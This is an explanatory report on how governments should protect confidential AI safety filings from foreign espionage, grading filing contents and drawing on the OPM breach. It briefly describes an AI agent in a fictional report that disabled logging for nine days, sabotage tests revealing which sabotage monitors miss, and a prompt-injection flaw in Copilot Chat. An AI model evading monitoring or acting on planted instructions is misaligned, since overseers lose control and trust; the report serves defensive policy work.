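# Protecting government repositories of confidential AI developer reports from espionage

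## What AI developers must report to governments, and who keeps the reports

Governments have begun to require the companies that build the most capable AI systems to report confidentially on the dangers of those systems. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Officials want the reports because a company usually learns of a problem with its models long before anyone outside does. But reporting also puts closely guarded company information in a few public offices. If every leading developer files its secrets with one office, that office may become the best place to steal them. The risk depends largely on what the companies file and with whom.

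A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability and so falls under the reporting laws. A filing is a confidential report that a frontier developer must submit to a public agency, called the receiving agency. The repository is everywhere that agency keeps the filing, including email and backups. Internal use is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before the public can use them. AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems.

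When applied to a repository, "honeypot" means a collection of data so valuable that it attracts attackers. Security engineers also use the word for a decoy system that holds nothing worth stealing, which they plant to lure intruders and study them.

### The filings that the laws require

The two American laws with the most detailed filing duties are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote New York's RAISE Act. They share most of their wording. Both cover anyone who trains, or has begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in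 gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Europe's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers of such models can meet their duties under the Act. These developers file their reports with the Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models.

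| Law | Filing | Who files | When | Receiving agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53 | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |
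| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts | DIGIT |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration and disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | By 1 January 2027, then a statement at least every other year | DIGIT |
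| EU AI Act (since August 2025) | Serious incident report | Developers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety and security report on each model | Developers that signed the relevant chapter | Around the time the model goes on the market | AI Office |

Illinois joins this group at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, its SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but also requires independent audits of whether developers comply.

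New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that in New York this warning does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. Such an incident would therefore leave records in at least two places, and any police copy would not be covered by the protections of the state agency that receives the 72-hour report.

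### How much the American filings contain

An incident report in either state can be very short. It must give the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report, but neither law requires it to.

Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Both laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of a few listed forms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. A critical safety incident occurs when a catastrophic risk results in harm, or when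 loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, causes death or bodily injury. (Model weights are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model.) A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, even if no harm results, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

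If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a developer's weights and nobody got hurt, the theft alone would not meet the definition, so neither state could count on learning of it through this channel. California, at least, chose this narrow scope deliberately. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists, among the changes made to the bill, limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The receiving agencies will therefore probably hold few incident reports, though any they do hold could describe serious incidents.

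Every large developer sends the government a summary of internal-use risk roughly four times a year. The statutes are much looser here, because neither prescribes what a summary must contain. A company could describe in some detail how its unreleased models behave and how its staff use them, or it could write two carefully worded pages, and either would count as a summary. How much a thief would learn from the repository therefore depends largely on how company lawyers draft the summaries and how hard the agency presses for more.

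These summaries are confidential because California's legislators amended the bill. The same Assembly analysis records that the bill's public disclosure requirements had covered risk assessments for models in internal use. The amended bill instead had developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which created a government repository of them.

Much of what the two laws require never enters a government repository. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A company may redact passages in these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then keep the unredacted text for five years, but the statutes do not require it to give the agency a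 copy, so a spy who wanted the redacted passages would have to steal them from the developer.

Employees are another source of sensitive material in California. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. The company does not edit these reports before they are sent, so they could easily be franker than its own filings. They also go to a different office from the quarterly summaries.

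The European model report appears to be the most complete of these filings. Under the Code of Practice, a developer describes the model and its behaviour, gives its reasons for going ahead, and documents how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks, so the report is closer to a full assessment than to a summary. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by requesting further documents and information from the developer.

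### The offices that hold them

In California, developers submit reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services through an online portal. The state links to the portal from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Members of the public use the same portal to report suspected incidents.

Under New York's RAISE Act, developers report to a new office within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that DIGIT had just made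 its first full-time hire, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, and that more staff were due in the following weeks and months. Until then, existing department staff, some with experience in cybersecurity and AI, had done the work. DIGIT's portal opened on 10 November 2026. The department's current guidance sets fixed quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so the large developers' summaries will tend to arrive together.

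State offices that receive these reports may share some of them with other parts of government, and each transfer puts another copy in another office's systems. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. In New York, DIGIT may send both incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

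There is pressure to share these reports more widely. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal has clear appeal for small states that lack the staff to run their own regimes, but it would also let officials in many states open a filing made in one.

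Under both state laws, the state agency may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then satisfy the state law by following the federal rules, even if those rules don't require any report to the state. If Congress or a federal agency created such rules and the states designated them, incident reports that now go to separate states could all end up in one federal repository.

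As of December 2026, no single office receives every report. Developers file with an emergency-management agency in California, a financial regulator in New York and the AI Office in Europe, and Illinois is about to begin receiving reports. The American states receive mostly summaries. But the same large companies must file with each of these offices on much the same subjects. A company that has written a quarterly summary for California has little reason to write a very different one for New York, so an intruder might need to get into only one of the offices.

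### The Commerce Department's plan of 2024

The United States came fairly close to creating a central federal repository with much richer contents. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing powerful general-purpose models and from anyone who owned a very large computing cluster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September 2024, it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent (Federal Register, 2024).

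Each quarter, a company would have notified the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and very fast internal networking, or if it planned to do either within the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, seven days to answer any request for clarification, and 14 days to fix an incomplete response.

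The questions had to cover at least four subjects:

- training and development under way or planned, with the physical and digital protections around the training process
- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response
- anything else that bore on the models' safety and reliability, or on risks to national security

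These reports would have told the government more than a state summary does, including what each company intended to do next and how it protected its most valuable asset. The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to cross the thresholds and estimated the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, so the reports would have been substantial. In its proposal, the Bureau described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

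Companies were to send the notices by ordinary email to an address printed in the draft rule. The draft left the method for submitting the longer answers to later instructions, so the Bureau may have planned something safer for those. But even a notice alone would reveal that a named company planned a very large training run within six months.

The proposed rule never took effect. The Bureau had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which also ended the instruction the proposal was based on. By then, the Bureau had already collected answers to the January 2024 survey. A government can end a reporting programme in a day, but it still has to protect the files it has collected.

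### Reports on AI research automation

A newer proposal would give governments information that the state laws barely cover. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) considers the possibility that AI systems which do AI research will produce better AI systems, which do the research faster still, until years of progress happen in months or less. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They treat the scenario as uncertain but serious enough to prepare for, and their first recommendation is that governments get a view of what happens inside the companies.

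At present that view depends largely on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Other companies measure other things or release less. Chan and colleagues find that the current mandatory frameworks (they cite SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European Code of Practice) either cover the internal use of AI for research inadequately or do not specify which indicators a company must report. Under the two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use but need not state how much of its research AI systems now perform.

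In their view, policymakers should consider requiring standardized reports. Some figures in them would help to estimate whether a runaway acceleration is possible, such as how a company divides its research spending among human staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Others would show whether one had begun, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce or the pace at which algorithms become more efficient. The reports could also cover oversight, including how a company decides to expand internal use of a new system, where such systems take part in high-stakes research decisions, and what incidents have occurred.

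No part of this list is law in California or New York. It is a suggestion for consideration, without a draft statute. It still matters for the design of a repository, because a quarterly filing of this kind from every leading company, in a standard format, would let a reader compare the companies line by line. The current free-form summaries hardly allow that.

The federal government had shown little interest in a mandate by the time the paper appeared. That same month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the Trump administration was ignoring AI safety and that Republican leaders in Congress had left Washington early. Not all the reports need to go to a government archive. Chan and colleagues name both governments and third-party auditors as recipients, and they suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside certain companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission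 stations resident inspectors at power plants. These auditors or supervisors could read records on the developer's premises without sending copies elsewhere.

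## What the reports would tell a foreign intelligence service

Anyone designing a repository should first grade each item in a filing by how useful it would be to a spy. The grades will vary widely within one document. The same filing can contain a paragraph that would help a foreign service steal a model and ten pages that the company has already put on its website. An agency that protects both equally will probably protect the paragraph too little.

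### Four tests for each item

Four questions cover most of what a foreign service would want from a filing.

1. Does the item help the reader build better AI? A description of a training method does, while a general promise to take safety seriously does not.
2. Does it help the reader break into the developer? Network layouts, known weaknesses and the names of people with access all count.
3. Does it reveal timing or intentions? Examples are the start date of a training run, or a plan to hand some research decisions to AI systems.
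4. How soon does it go stale? A start date loses most of its value once the run begins, while the floor plan of a data centre may stay accurate for a decade.

An item's grade should be its highest result on the first three tests, not the average, because a spy needs only one use for it. The fourth test determines how long that grade lasts.

Timing and intentions are easy to underrate because an item can reveal them without any technical content. In their September paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues argue that a state might use runaway AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this could take or threaten pre-emptive action. A stolen filing could feed such fears if it showed that a company was close to automating all of its research, or calm them if it showed that the company was further from that point than the rival had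 thought. Chan and colleagues also suggest that countries consider norms for reporting early-warning indicators, so they presumably think rivals would be safer knowing some of this. A high grade for timing means that a foreign government would care about the item, but the agency still has to judge whether its theft would do harm.

### The sensitivity ratings that already exist

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a ready-made grading of how sensitive this information is. It appeared in March, six months before the paper on an intelligence explosion, and Alan Chan is the first-named author of both. It proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research and what follows from that, and assesses how sensitive the information for each metric would be.

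| Metric | Sensitivity | Main reason that the authors give |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on tests of AI research skills | Low | Companies tend to publish strong results anyway |
| Performance of AI systems, humans and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Low to moderate | Results could undercut marketing or alarm the public |
| Tests of whether oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Detailed breakdowns could reveal specific lines of attack |
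| Tests for tendencies such as sabotage and deception | Low to moderate | Bad scores would reflect poorly on products |
| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Low to moderate | Lagging companies may not want to show where they stand |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low | Answers are subjective and of little use to competitors |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | Answers could reveal internal decision-making and strategy |
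| How researchers spend their time | Low to moderate | Detailed figures could show priorities or weaknesses |
| Defects in research output that AI systems produce | Moderate to high | Figures could expose poor oversight |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Moderate to high | Incidents could damage confidence and reveal vulnerabilities |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Salaries could draw criticism, and targets could reveal strategy |
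| Distribution of computing power among activities | High | Figures show resources relative to competitors, and research productivity |
| Capital share (computing costs as a percentage of research spending) | Moderate | The figure shows how spending is structured, but no techniques |
| List of what AI systems may do, and with what human approval | Moderate to high | Lists could reveal security practices and vulnerabilities |

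The paper names four of these metrics as promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power, and capital share. All four are rated moderate or higher, and they include the only two rated high. This makes sense, because companies will often publish the harmless figures themselves, and a confidential channel is useful for the rest. But a government that followed the advice would fill its repository with the more sensitive metrics on the list, unless it collected only industry-wide totals, which the paper also suggests.

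Chan and colleagues based these ratings mainly on how disclosure would hurt a company, such as through bad publicity or a competitor learning its strategy. They mention vulnerabilities and security practices for a few metrics, but they did not rate the list for espionage risk, and a spy would rank it differently. An agency should therefore not simply copy the ratings into its security plan.

Sharing salaries could invite public criticism and make things awkward among colleagues. A foreign recruiter would also look through the list for people who felt underpaid. Companies might reasonably want to keep their capital share, the ratio of computing costs to total research spending, from competitors, but that single ratio gives a foreign service little to act on.

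In a sabotage test, a company tells an AI system to interfere with research, for example by inserting a back door into code, and counts how often its monitors notice. The overall detection rate would be of modest interest to a foreign intelligence service. A breakdown by type of sabotage would be very useful to a service planning its own tampering, because it would show which kinds the company tends to miss.

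### Techniques and numbers

Whether an item would help a rival build better AI depends mostly on whether it explains a technique or only measures a result. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, gives the fullest account of the techniques. It draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 specialists in AI and security. The paper defines an "algorithmic insight" as a novel technique, method or design know-how that materially improves an AI system. An insight may concern the initial training, the later refinement of a trained model, or ways to run the finished model cheaply and well. The definition excludes computing power, raw data and model weights.

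Algorithmic insights are valuable because they let developers do more with the same computing power. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A country short of advanced chips could therefore make up part of the shortfall by stealing methods.

Many insights are also hard to keep secret. Some of the most important are short enough to explain in conversation. RAND's example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Workshop participants thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

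The study lists 44 methods of attack. Spies can read a screen over someone's shoulder, coax a researcher into talking at a conference, bribe or threaten an employee, or approach a former employee. They can also look for less well-guarded copies in email attachments, chat logs, and drafts of papers and grant applications. The participants worried most about methods that work through people. A filing that explained a technique would add another copy in an office the company does not control.

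A number gives away much less than an explanation of how the company achieved it. If a company reports that it now needs half as much computing power as a year ago to reach the same score, a rival would learn that a large improvement was possible, but not how to get it. If the company adds that most of the gain came from a new way of filtering machine-written training text, the rival would know where to look and could skip many experiments that lead nowhere. The person drafting the report might think both statements equally harmless.

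Detailed numbers can also provide clues about techniques. If a company suddenly moves much of its computing power from initial training to later refinement, a rival could reasonably guess that the company has found a refinement technique that works.

Numbers can also help analysts judge whether automating AI research would set off an explosion in AI progress. In the September paper, Chan and colleagues use a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI systems do all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the growing AI workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and fades if *r* is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with a lot of uncertainty. A better estimate requires the breakdown of research spending that they want companies to report. A foreign government that stole these figures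 could make the improved estimate too, and might decide because of it to put far more money into automating its own AI research.

The RAND study gives a useful example of how to write about secret work safely. Dr. Chen, a hypothetical researcher who works on training data, needs to know something about another team's secret training recipe. A member of that team writes her a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of data, leaving out the techniques and settings. An intruder in Dr. Chen's systems would then get the summary but not the recipe. The example involves two teams in one company, but a developer could write to an agency in the same way.

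A government that steals a technique needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, although one without them could still sell the technique or pass it on. A technique may stay valuable for years or for only weeks, depending on how soon somebody else discovers it. An agency should therefore grade a technique by what the governments most likely to steal it could do with it, and assume that at least one of them has a serious AI industry.

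### Descriptions of a developer's security

The most dangerous content may be a description of how a developer protects its models, because it would help an attacker steal them. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring such descriptions. The department explained in the Federal Register that the defence industry would need to build these models into its products, and that officials had to know which ones were secure enough.

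A thief who copies a leading model's weights can immediately run and adapt the model without doing the research that produced it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain insights more strategically valuable than any single model, because a stolen technique, though it takes more work to exploit, can improve successive generations of models. They also point out that the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

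Someone planning to steal a model's weights normally has to find out where they are stored, who can approve a copy and what would raise an alarm. This takes time, and each attempt risks discovery. Full answers to the department's questions could have supplied much of this information. They could also have covered every company above the reporting threshold, so an attacker could have compared the companies' defences and picked the weakest.

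A detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker, even though good security should not depend on secrecy. Engineers try to design systems that stay safe even when an attacker knows how they work, and a company that can't survive a description of its defences has a bigger problem than its filings. This principle suits encryption, where an attacker can know the whole method and still lack the key, better than it suits guards, staff and daily habits. The experts in the RAND study thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and employees who fall for a trick. A filing that listed such faults before they were repaired would lead an attacker straight to them, and would reveal far more than a statement that the company meets a named security standard.

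Some of these faults would also last a long time. A company can change a password in minutes, but RAND warns that the strongest protections, such as hardened buildings and government-vetted staff, can take years to arrange. A spy who learned that a company lacked them might have years to use the information.

### A specimen quarterly report

The table below grades eight entries from a quarterly report by Larkfield, a fictional developer. The report goes well beyond what California or New York requires, and combines several of the proposed metrics with the kind of security description that the Commerce Department wanted. The grades are illustrative, and a real agency would want to check its own with counter-intelligence specialists.

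| Field and entry | Helps build better AI | Helps a break-in | Reveals timing or intentions | Goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems' share of research contributions: 41%, up from 33% last quarter | None | None | Medium | On publication, or within about six months |
| Capital share: 75% | None | None | Low | Within about a year |
| Computing power: initial training down from 55% to 40%, later refinement up from 15% to 30% | Medium | None | High | Within about six months |
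| Efficiency: half the computing power of a year ago for the same score, "mainly through a new filter for machine-written text" | High | None | Low | When rivals find the method, perhaps in months or years |
| High-stakes decisions: an AI system proposed the size of the next training run, which starts in February | Low | None | High | Mostly when the run starts |
| Subversion incidents: three, including an agent that switched off logging on a test server for nine days before anyone noticed | None | High | Low | When Larkfield fixes the monitoring |
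| AI permissions: coding agents may change training code without human review | None | High | Low | When Larkfield changes the rule |
| Protection of weights: two named sites, five named people who can approve a copy, no exit checks yet at one site | None | High | Low | Over months for the people and years for the buildings |

In several fields, most of the danger comes from a single detail. The efficiency entry would be rated low instead of high if it didn't mention the text filter. The entry on high-stakes decisions is rated high mainly because it gives a start date, and the account of the incidents would be much less useful to an intruder if it left out the nine days without logging.

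An agency needs some of these details more than others. Officials need to know when a training run will begin if they want to ask questions beforehand, and a regulator should hear about a lapse in logging. But they have little use for the names of the five people who control access to the weights, and a foreign service that learned those names would try to bribe, threaten or befriend them.

The entry on AI permissions might give an intruder a way in, because it would show a spy which of Larkfield's agents to target. If coding agents can change training code without review, an attacker who gets a malicious instruction to one of them may not need any employee's password. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a similar flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, an AI assistant for programmers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the flaw let attackers use planted instructions to extract source code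 and passwords or keys from private code repositories.

Fields can also reveal more together than separately, so an agency should grade the whole report as well as each entry. Larkfield's capital share of 75% reveals little by itself, but a spy who learned elsewhere that Larkfield spends $6 billion a year on computing for research could calculate that its total research budget is $8 billion, leaving $2 billion for staff and everything else. A series of quarterly reports would then show how quickly Larkfield was shifting its spending from staff to computing.

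The thief would also get any faults in the figures. In the March paper, Chan and colleagues warn that companies may define the same activity differently and some may understate automation for fear that the government will intervene. Outsiders would find these problems hard to detect. If Larkfield had counted generously, its 41% figure could mislead a foreign analyst as easily as an official in the receiving agency.

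### How publication lowers the value

A spy who steals a figure gains only the information that isn't already public. If Larkfield published its 41% figure, the entry's grade for timing would drop from medium to almost nothing.

Companies have already published figures of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that 26% of its research and development work was done with only high-level human supervision. Three months earlier, it had reported that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code, up from low single digits in January 2025. A foreign government that stole a filing with both figures in August would have learned the 26% figure a few weeks early, but by October it would have learned nothing new from either.

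OpenAI also published its own measurements in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Published figures can also be unflattering. Anthropic's 26% means that AI systems did not complete the other 74% of the work with so little supervision. A company might have wanted to keep that confidential, but it is now public, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

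However, the confidential reports keep some of their value to a spy even when companies publish figures themselves. As long as each company publishes in its own format, only someone with the standardised filings could easily tell which company was ahead. Companies also choose what to publish, and Chan and colleagues expect that they may omit weak results or report them selectively. The figures a company held back would therefore probably be more revealing than those it published.

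The grades also need regular revision, because companies sometimes stop publishing information they used to disclose. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for initial training. Outsiders can still use companies' spending to estimate how they divide their computing power, but not in fine detail. A filing that broke it down by activity would therefore be more useful to a spy now than when companies disclosed more.

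Publishing the last two fields in Larkfield's report would not solve the problem. If Larkfield announced what its coding agents could do unsupervised and who could approve a copy of its weights, a foreign service could learn both without breaking into the agency.

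## The 2015 OPM breach and the 2016 SEC EDGAR intrusion

Two thefts of confidential records from American government agencies bear closely on a repository of AI filings. In 2014 and 2015, intruders probably backed by a foreign state copied the background investigations of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which handled most of the federal government's vetting. In 2016, hackers working with stock traders for profit took unpublished company results from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of American stock markets. In both cases, the government had required people or companies to hand over the information.

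### What OPM held

Anyone who needs a security clearance to see classified information must first fill in a questionnaire called Standard Form 86, which ran to 127 pages online in 2015. The answers and the investigation that followed could cover a person's arrests, debts, relatives and friends. According to Krebs on Security (2016), the files often recorded drug use, gambling losses and visits to a doctor about mental health. The government asks about these things partly to find out who could be blackmailed, so someone who stole the files could use them to choose whom to blackmail and with what.

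OPM also kept the files for a long time. At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 16 June 2015, a congressman asked how far back the stolen records went. Donna Seymour, the agency's chief information officer, answered that they spanned an employee's whole career and that she did not know how old the oldest one was (House Oversight Committee, *OPM*, 2015).

At a second hearing eight days later, published as *OPM Data Breach* (2015), House Oversight Committee chairman Jason Chaffetz asked why the network held the forms of people who were not under investigation. He thought OPM should have isolated those forms. This is probably the most useful question anyone asked about the breach, because it applies regardless of the attackers' skill. OPM needed a form urgently for the few months of an investigation and only occasionally afterwards, but an intruder could reach it for decades.

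### Two intruders

The fullest account of the theft is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year-long investigation. The report calls the intruders X1 and X2.

OPM learned of the intruder X1 on 20 March 2014, when US-CERT, the federal team that responds to computer emergencies, warned the agency that data was leaving its network. OPM worked with US-CERT to watch X1 and gather intelligence rather than remove it immediately. This can be sensible if the watchers see everything the intruder does.

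While OPM was responding to the breach, the intruder known as X1 copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background investigations. The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) cites a witness from the response team, who said that the documents would show an attacker how the systems were built and might contain the names of accounts and machines.

On 7 May, X2 used genuine credentials to log in as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM. X2 installed malware and a back door, and nobody noticed. Later that month, OPM saw X1 load keystroke-logging software onto the computers of several database administrators, and decided it had watched long enough. On 27 May, OPM carried out an operation it called the "Big Bang", which expelled X1 but left X2 in place.

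The committee's staff concluded that the two intrusions were likely connected and possibly coordinated. If so, the manuals X1 stole may have helped X2 find the background investigations. The dates show that the agency knew little at each stage.

| Date | What the intruders did | What OPM knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | First known access to the network | Nothing; the evidence was malware found in 2015 |
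| Spring 2014 | X1 copied technical documents | It knew about X1 and was watching |
| 7 May 2014 | X2 logged in with a contractor's credentials | Nothing about X2 |
| June 2014 | X2 reached sensitive servers and probably the mainframe | It believed that it had cleared the network |
| July and August 2014 | X2 copied background investigations | Nothing |
| December 2014 | Personnel records left | Nothing |
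| About 26 March 2015 | Fingerprints left | Nothing |

OPM kept the personnel records in a Department of the Interior data centre. The intruder got into the data centre from OPM's network and stole them. At the June hearing, Interior's chief information officer said that investigators had so far found no sign that the intruder had taken any of Interior's own data.

In April 2015, a contractor working for OPM's security team noticed suspicious traffic to a web address, opmsecurity.org. The domain looked official, but someone had registered it a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, the comic-book hero Captain America. OPM reported the traffic to US-CERT on 15 April. By then X2 had been in the network for more than 11 months and had stolen the background investigation records about eight months earlier.

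The OPM intruders took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees and the background investigation records of 21.5 million people, including fingerprints for 5.6 million of them. Many of the victims had never applied for a clearance, because the investigation files also covered relatives.

OPM told the public about the theft of personnel records on 4 June 2015 and about the theft of background investigations on 9 July. In July 2014, press reports had forced the agency to admit that the intruder known as X1 had taken documents, but it said that no personal information had left its network. A second intruder, X2, was copying the background investigations at about the same time.

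Nobody will ever have a complete list of the losses from the OPM breach. Malware shows that someone was in the network in July 2012, but the first evidence of the activity that led to the known thefts dates from November 2013. OPM had kept so little record of its network traffic that the committee could not determine exactly how the attackers first got in. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported in its headline that nobody will ever know what they took.

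### The warnings and the missing controls

In every annual audit from 2007 to 2013, OPM's independent inspector general reported a serious weakness in how the agency managed security. Each office ran its own computer systems, and the people responsible for securing these systems often had no technical background and did the work on top of another full-time job. The agency also lacked a complete inventory of its servers and databases, so even good security tools could not have protected all of them.

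OPM's management of security had improved somewhat by November 2014, when the inspector general credited the agency with centralising responsibility for it. But the same audit found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems had no valid authorisation, the formal confirmation that a system meets security standards. About 65% of all OPM's systems ran on two of those 11.

The auditors advised OPM to consider shutting down the unauthorised systems. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, refused. She told Congress that a shutdown would have stopped payments to retirees and prevented the government from issuing new clearances. She also pointed out that the intruders were already inside when the auditors gave this advice.

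By November 2014, the intruder had already taken OPM's background investigation records, but did not take the personnel records until December or the fingerprints until the following March. A shutdown in November might have saved some of the personnel records and fingerprints, depending on which systems the intruder needed to reach them.

Two-factor authentication was probably the most important missing control. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, as well as a password. Federal agencies were supposed to have adopted it long before, but 99% of OPM users needed only a password, according to Nextgov's account of the committee's report. X2's stolen contractor credentials would have been much less useful if the network had also required a card.

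OPM began requiring two-factor authentication for remote logins in early 2015, and the committee's staff thought earlier adoption would have shut X2 out. The timing matters because X2 planted a back door soon after arriving, and stronger login checks do less to stop an intruder who has another way in. The requirement seems to have come too late to protect the fingerprints.

Members of Congress were especially angry that OPM had not encrypted the Social Security numbers, which Archuleta admitted at the first hearing. Encryption scrambles stored data so that a copy is useless without the key. Archuleta (2015) said that some of the agency's systems were too old for encryption. She added that, according to security experts, encryption would not have prevented this theft because the attackers had stolen privileged users' credentials and could decrypt the data.

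Andy Ozment, a senior cybersecurity official at the Department of Homeland Security, agreed. In testimony that Federal News Network reported, he explained that a system that decrypts files for its users will also decrypt them for anyone who logs in as one of those users. They were right about the kind of encryption that OPM was considering. But encryption can still limit a theft if each account can unlock only the few files its owner is working on. A thief with one contractor's account would then get only those files. OPM's intruder, X2, got much more by also obtaining accounts with wide powers.

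A government-wide monitoring system called EINSTEIN did not stop the theft. Chaffetz complained that it recognised only known intruders. Ozment defended it, saying it had played a key role in identifying the theft from Interior's data centre. Both could be right, because a system that compares traffic with a list of known intruders can detect a new intruder once someone adds it to the list.

OPM also spent only $7 million on cybersecurity in the 2015 financial year, the least of the 24 agencies listed in budget tables in the House Oversight Committee's report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which held sensitive information on far fewer people, spent $25 million. Archuleta testified that OPM had directed nearly $70 million to new security controls over two years, so the two OPM figures presumably cover different kinds of spending.

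The committee's staff called the breach preventable. Michael Esser, who led the inspector general's audits, believed that years of poor management had ultimately led to the breach, but when a congressman asked whether any of the specific failings had caused it, he said he didn't know enough about how it had happened. A password-only login clearly helped X2, but nobody can show that a well-defended OPM would have kept out a patient foreign service indefinitely.

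### The attribution to China and the damage

Security experts widely attribute the theft to hackers working for the Chinese government, but the committee did not do so publicly. According to Dark Reading, Chaffetz said he believed the attack came from overseas but did not say where.

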